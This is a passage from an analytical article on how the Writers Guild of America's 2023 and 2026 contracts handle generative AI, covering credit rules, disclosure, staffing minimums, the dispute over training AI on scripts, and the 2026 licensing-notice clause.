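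Under the September contract, the studio in that example must pay the writer at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra fee for working without assigned material. At the old contract's rates for a film costing $5 million or more, that is over two and a half times the rewrite fee. If the studio then hires a second writer to rewrite the first writer's script, it can pay the second writer the ordinary rewrite fee, and arbiters take the first writer's version into account when they decide the credit.

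The guild won nearly all of its demand that AI output not serve as source material. Under the September contract, unpublished AI text cannot lower a writer's credit or take away the writer's separated rights. The August offer had left a loophole for AI text that a studio published first. The contract closes most of it, because the companies promise not to publish AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". But a studio that bought a novel written by a chatbot from an unconnected publisher could still argue that the novel was source material.

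The guild did not win its ban on training AI with writers' work. Both sides instead reserved their rights. In one example in the agreement, a writer who holds reserved rights under Article 16.B, which deals with television, may still argue that those rights cover using a script to train AI. Coyle (2023) noted in the Associated Press article *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles* that nothing in the deal stops studios from training AI on scripts they own. In the podcast *Scriptnotes, Episode 613* (2023), the screenwriter Craig Mazin said he thought the guild would have "a tough case" in court, because it would be telling companies what they could do with their own copyrighted material. His co-host, John August, replied that writers had held back some rights in that material, including rights over remakes.

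### Terms the guild had not listed in May

Under the contract, a writer may use AI if the company consents, and must follow the company's policies on it. The company can refuse, for example because it fears losing copyright in the script. It cannot require a writer to use ChatGPT or a similar program to write, although it can require the use of software that checks for plagiarism. If a writer uses AI with the company's consent, the script still counts as the writer's own literary material, so the writer doesn't lose credit for it.

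That last rule narrows the duty to disclose AI material. According to WGA East's summary, a company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI or incorporates AI text. Under the agreement, the duty arises when a company gives a writer text "produced by" generative AI and instructs the writer to work from it. Since a script written with a chatbot's help is not "produced" by AI under the agreement, a studio could argue that it need not tell the next writer about the chatbot. The summary states that the agreement prevails where the two differ.

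Each company must also meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses and plans to use AI. This improves on the yearly talks about technology that the studios offered in the spring. The guild can ask about a particular company's plans, and it keeps its right under labour law to demand information it needs to enforce the article.

The law firm McGuireWoods judged the guild "tentatively successful" on its AI demands, which is fair for two of them but generous for the one on training. Coyle reported that the media executive Barry Diller said the writers had ended up with "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". That is too harsh, given how the contract affects the cost of an AI first draft. A stronger criticism would be that Article 72 protects writers whom a studio hires but does not require a studio to hire any.

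The new staffing rules do more about that, at least in television. Once a studio has ordered a series, the writers' room must have at least three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more. The studio must guarantee them 20 weeks of work, or the length of the room if that is shorter. It therefore can't generate ten scripts with AI and keep only two people to fix them. The rules do not apply if a single writer writes every episode. This exception is meant for writers who like to work alone, but it could also suit a studio that has AI drafts for a whole season. That writer would at least be owed the full fee for each script.

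### What Goodman and Keyser said about the deal

Goodman and Keyser gave TheWrap a joint interview just after the writers went back to work. Keyser answered the question about how hard it had been to negotiate over AI when so much about it was unknown. He said AI had been easier than other subjects when the two sides' leaders sat down together, but the legal language took a lot of time at the end. In his view, the guild got the "two vital things" it wanted.

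Keyser described two things the guild wanted. The first was protection for writers' future work, under which AI output is not literary material, the credited writer has to be a person, and AI cannot reduce that person's pay. The second concerned existing scripts. Keyser thought writers and studios were "on the same side" against outside firms such as OpenAI that might use the scripts without owning them. The studios' own use of the scripts was less clear, because the companies hold the copyright and the writers hold rights under their contract. Both sides would keep their rights and negotiate when those rights conflicted. Calling this compromise something the guild wanted is a stretch, since the guild had wanted a ban in May, but Keyser described its terms accurately.

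Goodman said that calls with the studios' chief executives before the September talks had suggested a more serious counterproposal, especially on streaming, and that it was "incredibly gratifying" when the studios offered something they had said they would never do. He said the writers "couldn't completely overthrow" pattern bargaining, the studios' habit of settling with one union and then pressing the same terms on the others, and had accepted some terms modelled on the directors' deal. But they had held out on the demands particular to writers, and he expected the actors, who were still on strike, to do the same for their own.

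Goodman did not use AI as an example, although it would have been a good one. Mazin thought the writers' AI terms were "markedly stronger" than those the directors had accepted in June.

On 29 September he and Keyser were the guests on Strike Talk, the screenwriter Billy Ray's podcast for the trade publication Deadline. Deadline (2023) describes the 55-minute episode as an account of what happened in the room and what writers gained, and does not mention AI. The subject may well have come up anyway, because two episodes that summer had featured a chatbot as the guest. On 11 October the guild posted *In Closing* (WGA, 2023), a video of Goodman's remarks to members. Its caption does not mention AI either, saying only that the remarks are about what writers won "through solidarity and determination".

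A later interview helps explain why Keyser and others did most of the talking about AI. The guild's magazine, Written By, published *Answering the Call to Serve* before Keyser and Goodman received a service award in April 2024. In it, Keyser said the committee "had a lot of messengers" and had split the work of explaining the strike among them. Goodman said he had relied on Keyser's "ability to put everything into context", and credited the guild's staff and captains with preparing members for the strike. Neither man discusses AI in the article, but Goodman had strong views on it and told Brookings that same winter that companies would get rid of writers as soon as they could.

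### The dispute over training after 2023

Mike Schur, the creator of *The Good Place* and a member of the 2023 committee, had worried that the companies might tell writers "we don't need you" before the contract ran out, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). That did not happen. The guild used its new right to meet the major studios one by one, and in 2025 it reported in *Written By* that it had seen no evidence of them generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI text. This finding depended partly on what the studios chose to tell the guild, but it is probably right for the large studios, because a writer handed a chatbot's draft at the rewrite rate would have had good reason to complain.

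Training AI on writers' work caused more trouble. As August pointed out in 2023, the contract does not bind the technology companies that build the leading models. The writers also do not own the copyright in most of their scripts, so they needed the studios to act. Writers and studios may have been on the same side, as Keyser said, but for a while only the writers seemed to treat the matter as urgent. On 11 December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, asking them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. In Written By it accused the studios of failing to defend their own property and urged them to "come off the sidelines".

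The guild has also supported other parties in court. In November 2025 it joined a brief defending a ruling that training AI on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use, the exception in American law that permits some copying without a licence. In October 2026 it joined two more briefs supporting The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

These cases could help writers less than the guild's language about theft implies. If AI companies need permission to train on films and scripts, they will have to buy it from the copyright owner, usually a studio. Writers would get a share only if their contract gave them one.

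By early 2026 the studios were beginning to make such deals, and The A.V. Club cited Disney's collaboration with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as an example. August, by then a co-chair of the negotiating committee, told The Hollywood Reporter that the guild accepted that the companies held the copyright but wanted payment for training and for AI output based on members' work. He compared this to residuals, saying that when employers make money from things derived from writers' scripts, "the writers get a share of that". This was the conflict between copyright and contract rights that Keyser had expected to negotiate later.

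### The 2026 contract

Snow (2026), in *Hollywood's AI war cools off*, reports that the studios refused to pay for AI training and that the guild dropped its demand for payment. The 2023 protections all carried over, and the agreement published by the WGA (2026) changes only the paragraph on meetings in Article 72. A company must now notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' material to train AI. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

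A studio must notify the guild only when it grants a licence to an outside firm for compensation, and the firm is training a commercial system, open to the public, to create new output. A studio that trains its own model on its scripts, or lets a sister company do so, owes the guild no notice under this paragraph. The agreement also sets no deadline for notice, so the guild may hear of a licence only after the studio has granted it.

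It is unclear whether the paragraph covers finished films. According to the WGA's summary of the contract, the paragraph applies to licences for scripts or for "the produced projects based on those scripts", but the agreement itself mentions only "literary material". A studio that licensed its films, without their scripts, to a company training a video generator on footage might therefore claim that it had nothing to report.

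The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that the deal made licensing "slightly more onerous" for the studios, which seems about right. The guild had put its effort into health insurance. Its summary projects at least $321 million in extra contributions to the health fund, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The guild also made a smaller gain related to the old worry about rewriting. A writer hired for a "page-one" rewrite, which replaces all or most of an existing script, now gets at least $57,500 on a high-budget film. For scripts that began with a human writer, this partly pays for work that is closer to writing a new screenplay.

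Members ratified the contract in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456. The WGA (2026) did not list AI among the gains when it announced the result, and the president of WGA East mentioned AI only as something to monitor. Neither Goodman nor Keyser was on the negotiating committee, according to the member list the WGA (2025) issued the previous November. August and Danielle Sanchez-Witzel led the committee, and its members included Schur and Danny Tolli, who had warned of an "Uber-fication" of Hollywood. The contract runs for four years instead of the usual three, so the guild will probably have to wait until 2030 to bargain again for a general right to payment when studios license scripts for training.
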